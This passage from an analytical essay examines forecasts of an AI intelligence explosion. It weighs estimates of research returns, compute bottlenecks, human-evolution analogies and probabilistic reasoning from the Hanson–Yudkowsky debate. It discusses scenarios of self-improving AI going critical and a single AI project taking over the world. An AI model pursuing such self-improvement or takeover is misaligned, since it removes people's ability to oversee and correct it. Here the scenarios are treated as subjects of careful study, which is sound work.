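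The reversal comes from whether the price is measured per unit of computing power or per full-size experiment. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it, which suggests that it was replacing labour. But the latest models grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages. If a company spends a growing share of its money on something that is getting more expensive relative to labour, it probably can't replace that thing with labour.

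Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for the computing power used in research, so they applied a ratio from a press report, which said that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments constant throughout their data, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing power differently. They describe the results as similar, but by their own theory the two values have opposite implications.

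Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote a later study, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls these findings inconclusive.

Some of the disagreement doesn't depend on the data. Eth and Davidson point out that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power. If people could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. They also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. The first point can be answered with Whitfill and Wu's second model, in which better algorithms improve the newest models just as much as they improve the experiments, so the number of experiments at the frontier doesn't change. The main disagreement is therefore about how much researchers can learn about large models from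 small ones, and whether AI systems doing research would be better at this than people are.

People could hold research back in the same way as computers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a limit for research in which AI can do a share s of the tasks and only humans can do the rest. Here σ measures how far extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another, and it is below 1. Even with unlimited computing power, research capacity can't exceed that of the human researchers alone multiplied by

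1 / (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is ten times human capacity when σ is zero, a hundred times when σ is 0.5, and 100,000 times when σ is 0.8. The first limit is close to the ninefold speed-up in the earlier example of a gradual handover, where every task had to be done in full. Someone who knew exactly how much of the work AI could do, but not σ, would still have very little idea how much faster research could become.

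### How fast algorithms have improved

To calculate r for AI, researchers also need to know how fast algorithms have improved, which they can't observe directly. They usually estimate how much less computing power a company needs each year to train a model with the same abilities. If the computing power needed falls to a third, algorithms have become three times as efficient.

Cunningham and colleagues start from an estimate that efficiency triples each year. They assume that research inputs also triple each year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the total number of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Growth rates are the logarithms of these yearly multiples, so r is ln 3 divided by ln 3, or 1.

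That result depends heavily on which estimate of efficiency they choose. Some estimates cover pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text, and others cover the whole process of building a model. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues also estimated the gain directly, by comparing how much computing power successive models needed to reach the same level of ability. The table shows the r that each estimate implies if research inputs triple every year.

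| Estimate of efficiency | Yearly gain | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whole process, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Whole process, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 |
| Direct comparison of models, lowest | 2 times | 0.6 |
| Direct comparison of models, median | about 10 times | 2.1 |
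| Direct comparison of models, highest | 400 times | 5.5 |

Ho and colleagues had few suitable models to compare and consider their direct method quite unreliable, so the 400-fold figure deserves little weight. Even without it, the implied r ranges from 0.4, at which automated research would slow down, to 2.1, at which it would accelerate sharply. The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. An estimate for pretraining omits improvements that a full account of AI research should include, which is a reason to think the higher figures are closer to the truth. But better data on research inputs could also change r. If efficiency tripled each year while inputs only doubled, r would be 1.6 instead of 1.

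The difference between small and large models in the table raises another problem. Cunningham and colleagues describe two simple ways algorithms and computing power might combine. In the first, a system's capability is its algorithmic quality multiplied by the computing power used to train it. In the second, better algorithms help in the same way, but only until their quality matches the available computing power.

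Suppose computing power is fixed at 100 units and algorithmic quality rises from 1 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000 in both models, so nobody could tell them apart from this record. If quality then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 100,000 in the first model but stays at 10,000 in the second. An AI that made major discoveries about algorithms would therefore transform the field under the first model, but would have to wait for more chips under the second.

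Algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones, which counts against treating overall progress as simply computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. But that doesn't establish that progress would stop without more computing power. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold each year since 2010, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at the next scale up. If computing power stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that suit the computers they have, and nobody knows how many of those remain to be found.

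## How the evidence needed depends on the precision of a prediction

Models can all predict that research would accelerate but differ on how fast, so someone who can't choose between them can still forecast an acceleration. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008, when Hanson wanted to check Yudkowsky's theory against the past.

### Yudkowsky's claim

Hanson had written that unless Yudkowsky could connect his ideas to the historical record or some other data, he couldn't have much confidence in them. In a reply that the two reprinted, Yudkowsky said this depended on "how much stress I want to put on them". To predict that the next growth curve would be exponential and put limits on its doubling time, as Hanson had done, he would need a much closer fit to the data than if he only asked easy questions.

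He gave two examples of easy questions. One was whether to expect fossil rabbits from the Precambrian, which ended more than 500 million years ago, long before there were mammals. Anyone who accepts evolution can answer no without knowing how fast it works. The other was whether self-improvement would stay within the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff. He thought the answer was also no, but far fewer people agree with him on this one.

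Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the same book, wrote more generally that the evidence Yudkowsky needs "will depend on the strength of the predictions he wants to make".

Yudkowsky called his method the weak inside view. It means studying the causes of something new and drawing loose conclusions, only where the evidence clearly favours one side. He would conclude that "things should speed up here", but not that a doubling time should be cut in half. He admitted that he had partly come up with this justification afterwards.

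In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed that researchers write down many possible growth curves for self-improving AI, discard those that conflict with history, and see what the rest predict. Even if this went well, he expected mostly yes-or-no answers to a handful of questions. He thought that whether AI would "go FOOM" was one of them, but he couldn't say how fast it would happen. He compared this to economics, where it is more reasonable to hope to learn whether more bank lending raises inflation than whether inflation will be above 2.3%.

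On some questions he expected to learn only that nobody could know the answer. His example was the date of advanced AI, which depends on several very uncertain quantities. He and his colleague Carl Shulman both had wide ranges for the date, and the middles were 45 years apart. He did not say the same about Hanson's doubling time, but his 2008 reply implies that Hanson's data were too thin for the limits he had set.

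### What precision costs

Part of Yudkowsky's claim follows from logic. An economy that doubles in a week to a month has sped up, so no evidence can make Hanson's range more probable than the broader claim that growth will speed up.

We can also calculate how much evidence the extra precision needs. If p is a claim's prior probability, meaning its probability before we look at the evidence, then the odds against it are (1 − p)/p to one. Each bit of evidence in its favour halves those odds. To bring the claim to even odds therefore takes

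log₂((1 − p)/p) bits

Suppose someone is sure that the next growth mode's doubling time will be between two hours and 15 years, but has no idea where in that range. Starting from 15 years, it takes 16 halvings to get down to two hours. If the person treats each of the 16 steps as equally likely, the formula gives these results:

| Claim about the next doubling time | Prior probability | Bits needed for even odds |
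|---|---|---|
| Less than three weeks | 1/2 | 0 |
| Between a week and a month | 13% | 2.7 |
| Between 11 and 21 days | 1/16 | 3.9 |
| In one particular range about 1% wide | 1/1,000 | 10 |

Raising any of these claims from even odds to 90% takes another 3.2 bits, however precise it is.

By this measure, three observations, each twice as probable if Hanson's range is right as if it is wrong, would be enough to bring the range above even odds. But such observations are hard to find, because evidence that fits a doubling time of 12 days usually fits one of 13 days almost as well.

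If an estimate is an average of independent cases, its typical error is the spread of the cases divided by the square root of their number. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cases, and halving it ten times takes about a million times as many. Hanson's forecast used two transitions, so he would have needed eight to halve the error and 32 to halve it again.

Even someone who knew the exact average of past speed-ups could not precisely forecast the next one. If past speed-ups varied widely, the next could be far from their average. Similarly, someone who knows the average height of adults to the millimetre still can't say how tall the next person through the door will be.

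We can't measure the spread from only one case. In his 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky returned to his comparison of humans and chimpanzees and acknowledged that "we're trying to reason from one sample" (*Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*). One case can show that modest changes to a brain can produce a large gain in ability, but not how often this happens or how large the next gain would be.

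### The range that Hanson's figures support

Hanson's magazine forecast started from past speed-ups of 60-fold and 250-fold and a current doubling time of 15 years. An excerpt on the economics site Econlib (2008) includes the forecast's condition, "If a new transition were to show the same pattern as the past two". If that condition holds in the sense that all three speed-ups come from the same distribution, we can work out how wide a range the two past figures support.

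Because speed-ups are ratios, it makes sense to use their logarithms. The base-10 logarithms of 60 and 250 are 1.78 and 2.40. Their average is 2.09, which corresponds to a speed-up of 122 times and a new doubling time of about 45 days. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.44. The average is uncertain too, since it comes from only two cases, so the spread to use for a new case is larger:

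0.44 × √(1 + 1/2) = 0.54

If the speed-ups are lognormally distributed, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, then the distance of the next case from the average, in units of 0.54, follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom (the number of cases minus one). Extreme values are much more likely under this distribution than under a bell curve, because two cases may be close together by luck.

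If the next mode were no faster than the present one, the logarithm would be zero, which is 3.9 units below the average. The t-distribution puts 8% of the probability below that point, so there is a 92% chance that the next mode will be faster. Half the probability lies within one unit of the average, which corresponds to a doubling time between about 13 days and five months. A range that covers 95% of the probability has to extend 12.7 units in each direction, from 0.6 seconds to about 800,000 years, a span of more than 13 powers of ten.

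That range isn't credible, because we know from other sources that an economy can't double in less than a second. But a forecaster who gives a narrower range has to base it on something other than the two speed-ups. For example, if we knew that the true standard deviation was 0.44, the 95% range would shrink to between four days and 17 months.

Hanson's published range was a week to a month. The calculated chance of a result in that range is about 22%, or 33% if we start from the preferred model's doubling time of 6.3 years instead of 15 years.

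The table repeats the calculation with the speed-ups from Hanson's two earlier models.

| Source of the speed-ups | Speed-ups | Chance that the next mode is faster | 50% range for its doubling time | Longest time in the 95% range divided by the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine article | 60, 250 | 92% | 13 days to 5 months | 44 trillion |
| Preferred model | 140, 150, 250 | 99.7% | 10 to 18 days | 23 |
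| Sum of four curves | 4, 15, 150, 270 | 90% | 26 days to 2 years | 1.2 million |

This supports Yudkowsky's principle. The probability of a speed-up is at least 90% in all three sets of figures, but the predicted range for its size is much wider in some than in others. Adding a third case that happens to resemble the first two is enough to turn an absurdly wide range into a narrow one.

The high probabilities in the third column are weaker evidence than they look. Hanson's models could only produce accelerations, so every speed-up on his lists had to be greater than one. The calculation also assumes that a new mode will come and will resemble the old ones. Hanson estimated a quarter to a half chance that the series will end. If growth would then be as likely to slow down as to speed up, the 92% falls to between 71% and 82%.

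### Rough questions that are hard to answer

A question can be hard even if its answer contains no numbers. Yudkowsky's example from biology is whether the evolution of sex should have led to more new species or fewer. Sex seems to speed up adaptation, which suggests more. But it also mixes genes throughout a population, which may keep the population from splitting and so suggests fewer. Yudkowsky didn't try to answer the question. To do so, we would have to know roughly how large both effects are.

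Economic growth also depends on two opposing effects. In the passage that Econlib quoted, Hanson wrote that growth tends to slow as innovators use up the easy ideas, and to speed up as a larger economy explores more of them. If one effect is ten times as strong as the other, crude estimates of both are enough to predict whether growth will slow or speed up. If they differ by 5%, the estimates have to be very accurate.

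The Chicago reactor that Yudkowsky used to introduce k shows how good the evidence for a precise prediction can be. The physicist Enrico Fermi had calculated that the pile would sustain a reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers of uranium bricks. Rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, kept the reaction from starting while his team added the 57th layer. The team then pulled one rod out six inches at a time, and after each pull the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the number would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, long enough for 14 doublings, or growth of about 16,000 times.

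The reaction would keep growing if k was above 1 and level off if it was below. The true value was 1.0006, so someone who knew k to within 1%, which is very precise by the standards of economics, could not have answered this yes-or-no question. In a nuclear bomb k is about 2.3, so even an estimate of half the true value would have given the right answer.

If Fermi had been able to estimate k only by averaging noisy measurements, the number he needed would have depended on the distance between k and 1. Halving that distance quadruples the number of measurements needed for the same confidence. The bomb's k is about 2,200 times as far from 1 as the pile's was, so he would have needed nearly five million times as many measurements for the pile as for the bomb.

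The right answer to the rough question, "It will keep growing," would also have left out how fast the reaction would grow. About 0.6% of the neutrons in such a reaction come out late, from the further breakdown of the fragments of split atoms. Without them, the pile's k was only 0.9946, so its growth had to wait for the late neutrons, and people could watch it for half an hour and then stop it. Raising the overall k by about 0.6% would have brought k to 1.0006 even without the late neutrons. The same answer would still have been right, but the neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times as fast, and people could not have watched the growth for half an hour before stopping it.

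Yudkowsky thought we know too little about intelligence to make a calculation like Fermi's, but that we might be able to answer the cruder question of whether self-improving AI would go critical. This view is reasonable if k for AI is far above 1, as he believed. But if k is only slightly above 1, as he described Hanson's position, the cruder question is as hard as Fermi's. The two sides therefore also disagree about whether the question is easy, and Yudkowsky can't assume that it is without assuming much of his conclusion. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, so the research evidence so far looks more like the pile than the bomb.

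He also suggested the easier question of whether adding more and more bricks would eventually make the pile's output double quickly. This question avoids the problem of the boundary, because k only has to pass 1 at some point. But we couldn't use a forecast of that kind to predict when this would happen.

### Vague claims that are still improbable

A claim without numbers can also have a low prior probability, which raises the number of bits it needs. After Yudkowsky explained the weak inside view, Hanson asked for the analysis behind Yudkowsky's actual expectations. As Hanson listed them, Yudkowsky expected that people would write AI by hand rather than copy a human brain, and that it would arrive within a few decades as a single machine suddenly able to take over the world. This combines at least four claims, about how people will build the AI, when it will arrive, how many there will be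 and how abruptly it will gain power. If the four were independent and each had a probability of 1/2, the combination would have a probability of 1/16 and need 3.9 bits to reach even odds, the same as the claim that the economy will double in 11 to 21 days.

The parts may not be independent. For example, an AI that gains power very abruptly is more likely to be alone, because its rivals have less time to catch up. The whole prediction would then be more probable than 1/16, but still less probable than its least probable part.

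Hanson's forecast was more precise than Yudkowsky's about growth rates, but that alone doesn't make it less probable. A precise forecast is only guaranteed to be no more probable than a rougher version of the same forecast, and Yudkowsky's was not a rougher version of Hanson's. The economy could double every month without any single AI taking over. Yudkowsky also claimed more than Hanson about who would benefit and how suddenly. Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, so by his estimate that claim needed at least 6.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

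A long, regular record can support quite precise forecasts for a few more years. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he wouldn't bet against someone who extended Moore's Law to 2015, because it had been fairly steady so far and he saw no reason to expect its causes to change by then.

Yudkowsky also argued that a smooth takeoff is the more precise claim, so its supporters should have to provide the evidence. He called the forecast of an abrupt takeoff an antiprediction, meaning a forecast that sounds startling but only denies that the truth lies in some narrow range. In Sotala's account, he compared people who object to such forecasts to a man who puts his chances of winning the lottery at fifty-fifty because he either wins or doesn't.

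A two-gigahertz processor can carry out about 10¹⁵ steps one after another in a week, and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky argued that if an AI can improve itself to superintelligence at all, it will probably need fewer than 10¹⁵ steps or more than 10¹⁹, because the range between them is narrow. If some AIs need less than a week and others more than a century, the faster ones will reach superintelligence first.

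How much evidence a prediction needs depends on the range we compare it with. Suppose a takeoff could take anywhere from a single processor step to the number of steps the processor could have carried out since the beginning of the universe. That range spans about 27 powers of ten, and the gap between a week and a century covers about a seventh of it. The prediction that a takeoff will last between a week and a century would then need 2.6 bits of evidence to reach even odds. But hardly anyone thinks that an AI could become superintelligent in a few steps or would need billions of years. If the plausible range is from an hour to ten thousand years, a week to a century covers nearly half of it, and the prediction needs about a fifth of a bit.

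The lottery is different because we know how many combinations there are. Hanson was not persuaded, and said the outcome depended on things like how easily people or machines could find many powerful improvements to an AI's design in a short time.

### More data about a process that has changed

The square-root rule applies only if all the cases, including the next one, come from the same process. If four past transitions let a forecaster estimate the average speed-up to within 40%, 64 would reduce the error to 10%. But if AI's effect on growth differs from that of the earlier transitions by a factor of ten, a forecaster with 64 cases will still be wrong by a factor of about ten, while being more confident in the estimate than a forecaster with four.

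Making a forecast less precise doesn't solve this problem. Every earlier time Fermi's team pulled out the rod, the number of neutrons had levelled off. Someone who knew only the graph of neutron counts would have expected it to level off again. That forecast contains no numbers, but it would still have failed. Fermi did better because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky wrote that if Fermi had only trusted the graph, or piled on bricks to see what happened, students at the University of Chicago would have been in danger.

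A trend can also reverse without a large change in its causes. Yudkowsky's example was house prices, which rose for a long time and then fell.

We can base the forecast that growth will speed up on Hanson's list of past accelerations or on an account of what AI would change. The first approach assumes that the next transition will be like the earlier ones, as does his forecast of the doubling time. The second doesn't depend on the list, but the account has to be right about which effects are strongest.

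### What a correct forecast gains

A forecast that takes little evidence to justify also provides little evidence for its theory when it comes true. Suppose a theory gives a 60% chance that the economy's doubling time will fall to between a week and a month, and someone with no theory gives a 13% chance, as in the earlier table. If it happens, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, which is 2.2 bits of evidence for the theory. If it doesn't, the theory gave the actual outcome a 40% chance and the person with no theory gave it 87%, which is 1.1 bits of evidence against the theory.

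If a prediction had a prior probability of one half, its coming true can give a theory at most one bit of support, even if the theory implied it with certainty. Faster growth after AI takes over research will not help anyone choose between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because they both expected it.

Some rough forecasts can't be proven wrong either. Someone who predicts that growth will speed up, without saying when or after what event, can always answer that it hasn't happened yet. Adding a deadline makes the forecast testable but also more precise, so it needs more evidence in advance.

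Yudkowsky avoided this problem in one case by giving a condition instead of a date. He said that progress ought to speed up if much faster minds replaced human engineers, and that he would be "downright indignant" if it slowed down instead. Suppose he gave a speed-up a 99% chance and a rival gave it 50%. He would score just under one bit more than the rival if progress sped up, and 5.6 bits less if it didn't.

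## What a rough forecast of an abrupt takeoff can rest on

A forecast of an abrupt takeoff can leave out dates and growth rates, but it still needs a reason to expect a sharp break. Yudkowsky offered four kinds of reason that don't involve extending a curve: human evolution, the advantages AI would have over human researchers, the number of ways a break could happen, and the range of possible timescales.

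### Human evolution

A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans have been to the Moon. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky gave more evidence for his claim that evolution didn't run into sharply diminishing returns on the way from chimp-like ancestors to humans. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of ours, to *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million to get to us. If the later change had been ten times as hard, it would have taken 32 million years at the same pace. He admitted that these species are arbitrary markers, but brain size also seems to have grown at a steady or slightly rising rate over the whole period.

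Genetics gives a further reason to doubt that returns fell sharply. If a mutation raises its carriers' fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring they have) by a fraction s, it has a 2s chance of spreading through a population of N individuals. Spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. With half a million individuals and an s of 3%, the chance is 6% and the spread takes 875 generations, or about 22,000 years. With an s of 0.03%, the chance is 0.06% and the spread takes over two million years, longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared. If improvements to the brain had become that much less useful, the brain would have almost stopped evolving.

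The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If our ancestors had gained little from extra thinking, brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because less tissue could have done the same thinking. Brains grew instead, so Yudkowsky concluded that better brain design had made a larger brain more worthwhile. He thought that if natural selection could make such gains without foresight, researchers able to redesign their own minds should do much better.

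*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's objection that evolution was not selecting for the abilities that set humans apart. Making technology, doing science and accumulating culture did little to help chimpanzees, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could have gone unused for millions of years. Similarly, a farmer who has bred cattle only for meat could raise milk yields quickly by starting to breed for milk, but a dairy farmer could not, because he already breeds for it. AI developers are more like the dairy farmer, since they have been trying to build useful systems all along.

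AI Impacts similarly argues that if something had selected for human-like success from the start, it would probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were like us but somewhat less capable. The transition from chimpanzees to humans would then have looked much smoother.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate* pointed out that simple changes must have made our ancestors better at accumulating culture, or we wouldn't be here. This shows that small changes can produce large gains, but not that AI developers would overlook such changes. That depends on how thoroughly the AI industry searches, which we can't learn from fossils.

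Culture could also explain much of the gap. Humans can build rockets, which nobody could do alone, because language lets knowledge build up across many people and generations. If most of our advantage came from crossing that threshold, AI can't cross it again. Yudkowsky replied that humans may be only 1% of the way across, since we can't copy skills directly between brains, as AIs could. He accepted that the first 1% might be worth more than the other 99%, but noted that printing seemed to bring larger gains than speech or writing had. He was "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past".

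That scepticism is reasonable, because we have no reason to think a species as young as ours has reached the limit of what minds can do. But it supports only the claim that further thresholds exist. An AI might take decades to reach the next one, or cross it gradually.

Another problem is that the process we are studying produced us. On planets where intelligence never evolved, nobody is there to notice, so an extremely unlikely event could look likely to us. Yudkowsky illustrated this with lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have opened the locks at roughly even intervals, even if one lock usually takes ten hours and another a hundred.

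By the same reasoning, we should expect long gaps between the highly improbable steps in our history. Complex cells and multicellular life each took about a billion years, so they are good candidates. Mouse-like ancestors took only about 50 million years to evolve into humans, and *Australopithecus* took a tenth of that. Evolving mice could therefore have been much harder than it looks, because we may have been lucky, but the steps between chimpanzees and humans were probably not much harder than they look.

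Even if the last stretch, from *Homo erectus* to us, was easy for evolution, it may not be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky expected engineering to be easier than evolution throughout, because engineers can plan ahead and so can build things that are very rare in nature, such as freely rotating wheels. He said that if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they then needed another 90 to reach the human level. But AI hasn't developed in the order that brains did. In 1997 a program beat the world chess champion, but no robot could cross a cluttered room as well as a cat. The stretch from *Homo erectus* to us may therefore not correspond to any particular stretch of AI research.

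### Faster, larger and better minds

Hanson's model of an economy with computer workers let the number of workers grow but left out other ways to use computing power. Yudkowsky listed running minds faster, making them larger and designing them better. He thought better design would help most and extra workers least. He expected that on many intellectual problems, researchers with brains four times as large would probably help significantly more than four times as many ordinary researchers.

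Yudkowsky had little data to support this ranking. Human brain size correlates with measured intelligence at only about 0.3, and differences in childhood nutrition may explain some of that. But he thought that each effect clearly pointed "way up", so a forecast without them would be too low. Hanson replied that leaving something out of a formal model doesn't mean treating it as negligible, and that every model has to leave something out. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought that this omission would bias the result in a predictable direction.

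This kind of reasoning can work without exact figures. If a builder's estimate for a house includes materials but not wages, we can tell it is too low without knowing what bricklayers earn, as long as the builder hasn't overestimated the materials. A growth model that leaves out faster minds may also leave out things that slow research down, such as waiting for equipment.

In some fields, access to equipment limits progress more than thinking speed does. Yudkowsky said it was easy to imagine that doubling the speed of every astronomer would only make them twice as frustrated about telescope time. Progress in high-energy physics depends on building accelerators, while mathematicians need little more than time to think. AI research falls somewhere in between, and Whitfill and Wu's conflicting results show that we know little about where.

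He replied that people have had little reason to build much faster instruments, because slow human researchers would still have limited progress. Once instruments became the limit, more money would go into improving them. He also argued that an AI would choose the improvements that give the quickest returns, such as better software, over building new chip factories. Suppose a factory multiplies its investment by a hundred in a year, while software changes yield a 0.1% improvement every hour. Reinvesting the hourly gains for a year would produce about a 6,300-fold return.

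However, the hourly gains overtake the factory only if they continue for 192 days. Yudkowsky accepted that software changes would eventually reach a ceiling. If they reached it after a month, the AI would have roughly doubled its abilities, and further gains would have to wait for hardware.

Yudkowsky also thought that people overestimate how hard it would be to match human researchers. A crude count of the signals in seven billion brains gives about 10²⁶ operations a second. But few people do research, and those who do need sleep, spend years in school and repeat each other's work. If one person in 100,000 works on the relevant problem, for a fifth of the week and with a tenth of their brain, the total falls to 2 × 10¹⁹, about what 20,000 leading AI chips from 2023 can do. Several companies had more chips than that by 2024 and still needed human researchers, so we can learn little from the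 count unless AI also uses its operations as effectively as people do.

The advantages of AI are good evidence that research would speed up, but weaker evidence that it would speed up abruptly. If waiting for experiments takes a tenth of the time in some field, faster thinking alone cannot make that field more than ten times as fast. Even if all the neglected causes speed research up, their combined effect may be modest.

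### Several routes to a sharp rise

In his 2008 post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky argued that a sharp rise could happen in several ways and that one would be enough. He gave three arguments, each short enough to fit on a T-shirt:

- If computing power doubles every 18 months, progress should change once computers do the research.
- Our brains are so similar to chimpanzees' and so much more powerful that small improvements in design must bring large gains.
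- Humans have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, whereas an AI could suddenly acquire a thousand times as much computing power.

Suppose each of the three arguments has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the chance that at least one is right is about 49%. Someone who rejected each argument separately as unlikely would miss a nearly even chance of a sharp rise.

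That figure depends heavily on the arguments being independent. The post quotes an example in which a prosecutor offers three possible motives for a murder, any of which would make the defendant guilty. If the defendant was in another city that night, all three fail together. Arguments for an abrupt takeoff can also share a weak point. In the table, each argument stays at 20% and only the relationship between them changes.

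| Relation between the three arguments | Chance that at least one is right |
|---|---|
| No two can be right together | 60% |
| Independent | 49% |
| All need a condition that has a 40% chance of holding, and each then has a 50% chance | 35% |
| All are right or all are wrong | 20% |

Yudkowsky's arguments are closer to the bottom half of the table. Two of them compare humans with chimpanzees, so both would be weaker if culture explained the difference, and all three assume that progress depends on more or better thinking. One commenter also challenged the argument from brain size, writing that bottlenose dolphins have twice the brain volume of ordinary dolphins but aren't massively more powerful. Yudkowsky himself thought that most of our advantage came from better design, not size.

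AI Impacts' eleven arguments for a discontinuity also overlap. If they were independent and each had a 5% chance of being right, there would be a 43% chance that at least one was right. But the researchers treat the argument from brain size as closely related to the broader one from human evolution. They also think that the ability to copy an AI cheaply could make a jump larger but not cause one, so that argument doesn't raise the chance of a jump.

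We can also describe the same future as a list of obstacles. Suppose that takeoff will be abrupt only if AI overcomes shortages of computing power, slow experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it has a 70% chance of overcoming each, and these chances are independent, it has a 34% chance of overcoming all three. An abrupt takeoff therefore looks less likely when we list obstacles than when we list routes. To use the 49% figure, a forecaster has to be sure that the 20% for each route already allows for the obstacles on it.

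### A takeoff between a week and a century

Yudkowsky's antiprediction, that a takeoff will probably last less than a week or more than a century, depends on treating each power of ten in the number of operations needed as about equally likely. At two gigahertz, 10¹⁵ operations take about six days and 10¹⁹ take 158 years, though they are only four powers of ten apart. If the number needed could be anywhere from 10¹² (about eight minutes) to 10²² (about 158,000 years), there is a 40% chance that the takeoff lasts between six days and 158 years.

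Someone who is just as uncertain could spread the probability differently. The table compares four ways of doing so.

| How the forecaster spreads the probability | Under 6 days | 6 days to 158 years | Over 158 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over powers of ten, from 10¹² to 10²² | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Evenly over the number of operations, from zero to 10²² | 0.00001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Bell curve over powers of ten, centred on 10¹⁷, standard deviation of 3 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
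| The same bell curve, standard deviation of 1 | 2% | 95% | 2% |

The second row is hard to defend because it gives every length in years the same probability, so a takeoff of 100,000 years is as likely as a takeoff of one year. Powers of ten are a more natural scale for something so uncertain. But the last row is also on that scale, and it gives a takeoff of intermediate length a 95% chance. A forecaster might choose it if they think AI research consists of experiments that take days or months and a takeoff would require many of them.

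A single fact can change the result a lot. Suppose a takeoff requires at least one training run, and each takes more than six days. That removes the first column and raises the 40% in the top row to 57%. The antiprediction depends on the assumption that we know almost nothing about what a takeoff involves, so it weakens as we learn more.

Yudkowsky's claim in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* that aliens would not have a sense of humour has the same weakness. It sounds like a specific prediction but only denies that they share one peculiar human trait. A commenter replied that useful traits tend to evolve repeatedly, so other species may well have the ones we have. Even rhyme, which looks like a quirk of human taste, makes poems easier to remember for any creature whose memory works by association. A small part of the range of outcomes can be quite probable if something makes outcomes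 cluster there.

Yudkowsky's point that faster AIs would overtake slower ones depends on how different the AIs are. In the top row, any one AI has a 30% chance of a takeoff in under six days. If five projects used unrelated designs, the chance that at least one would be that fast would be 83%. If the difficulty depended on something all five had in common, the chance would stay at 30%. Yudkowsky called his argument "pretty naive", and it is most useful as a warning against assuming that AI must develop on a human timescale.

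### What "abrupt takeoff" often includes

People often use "abrupt takeoff" to mean a rise in AI ability that is sudden, goes far beyond the human level, puts one project ahead of all others and comes with little warning. The probabilities in the table are invented, and each is conditional on the claims above it being true.

| Claim | Probability if the claims above are true | Probability of all claims so far |
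|---|---|---|
| Progress speeds up sharply when AI takes over research | 50% | 50% |
| It continues until AI is far beyond human ability | 60% | 30% |
| One project gets far ahead of the rest | 40% | 12% |
| Outsiders have little warning | 50% | 6% |

Each figure is at least 40%, but the full forecast has only a 6% chance of coming true. Someone who defends the first claim and then plans for all four is much more confident than their argument justifies. The same applies to forecasts of a smooth takeoff if "smooth" comes to mean steady growth, many equal competitors and years of warning.

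Christiano's own estimates show a similar gap. He once gave about a 30% chance that the economy would double in one year without first having doubled over four years. He gave perhaps a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme future Yudkowsky had in mind.

The arguments from evolution, faster minds and the antiprediction bear on how fast and how far AI might improve, but much less on who would lead. Christiano has argued that because AI projects now cost billions of dollars, a takeover by a team of nine looks even less likely than it did in 2008. He thinks it is more realistic to ask whether a company worth $10 trillion could quickly grow to $300 trillion. That would still be an enormous change, but it would not come from a small group taking the world by surprise.

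The amount of warning also matters. A commenter on *The problem* pointed out that if AIs about as good as people at most remote work exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, the superhuman ones will arrive in a very different world. People would have years of experience with the earlier AIs and could use them to prepare. This could happen even if the final rise in capability were very steep.

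One commenter on *Contra Hanson on AI risk* complained that the full scenario combines several unlikely assumptions whose only support is that they are logically possible. An answer in the discussion is that if simple programs exist that can plan their way to almost any goal, that one premise supports several parts of the scenario. The parts are then much more likely to be true together, but more of the scenario depends on that premise.

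### Whether anyone could prove the forecast wrong

Critics of Yudkowsky have also said that nobody can test a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligent AI and none about the systems that come before it. This makes a forecast with no date even harder to test.

Yudkowsky answered in part that we can test the theory's premises against the past. He recommended asking what the world would look like if a belief were false. If evolution had faced steeply diminishing returns on intelligence, he would expect several species to be close behind us, because the leader would have slowed down while the others caught up. Poison follows this pattern, since millions of species are poisonous and none has pulled far ahead of the rest. The absence of any rival to humans therefore counts in favour of his view, though we may have crowded out our closest rivals.

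This is a real test, but only of a premise. Even if the returns to brain evolution were as high as he thought, AI could still develop gradually, for example if hardware limited its progress.

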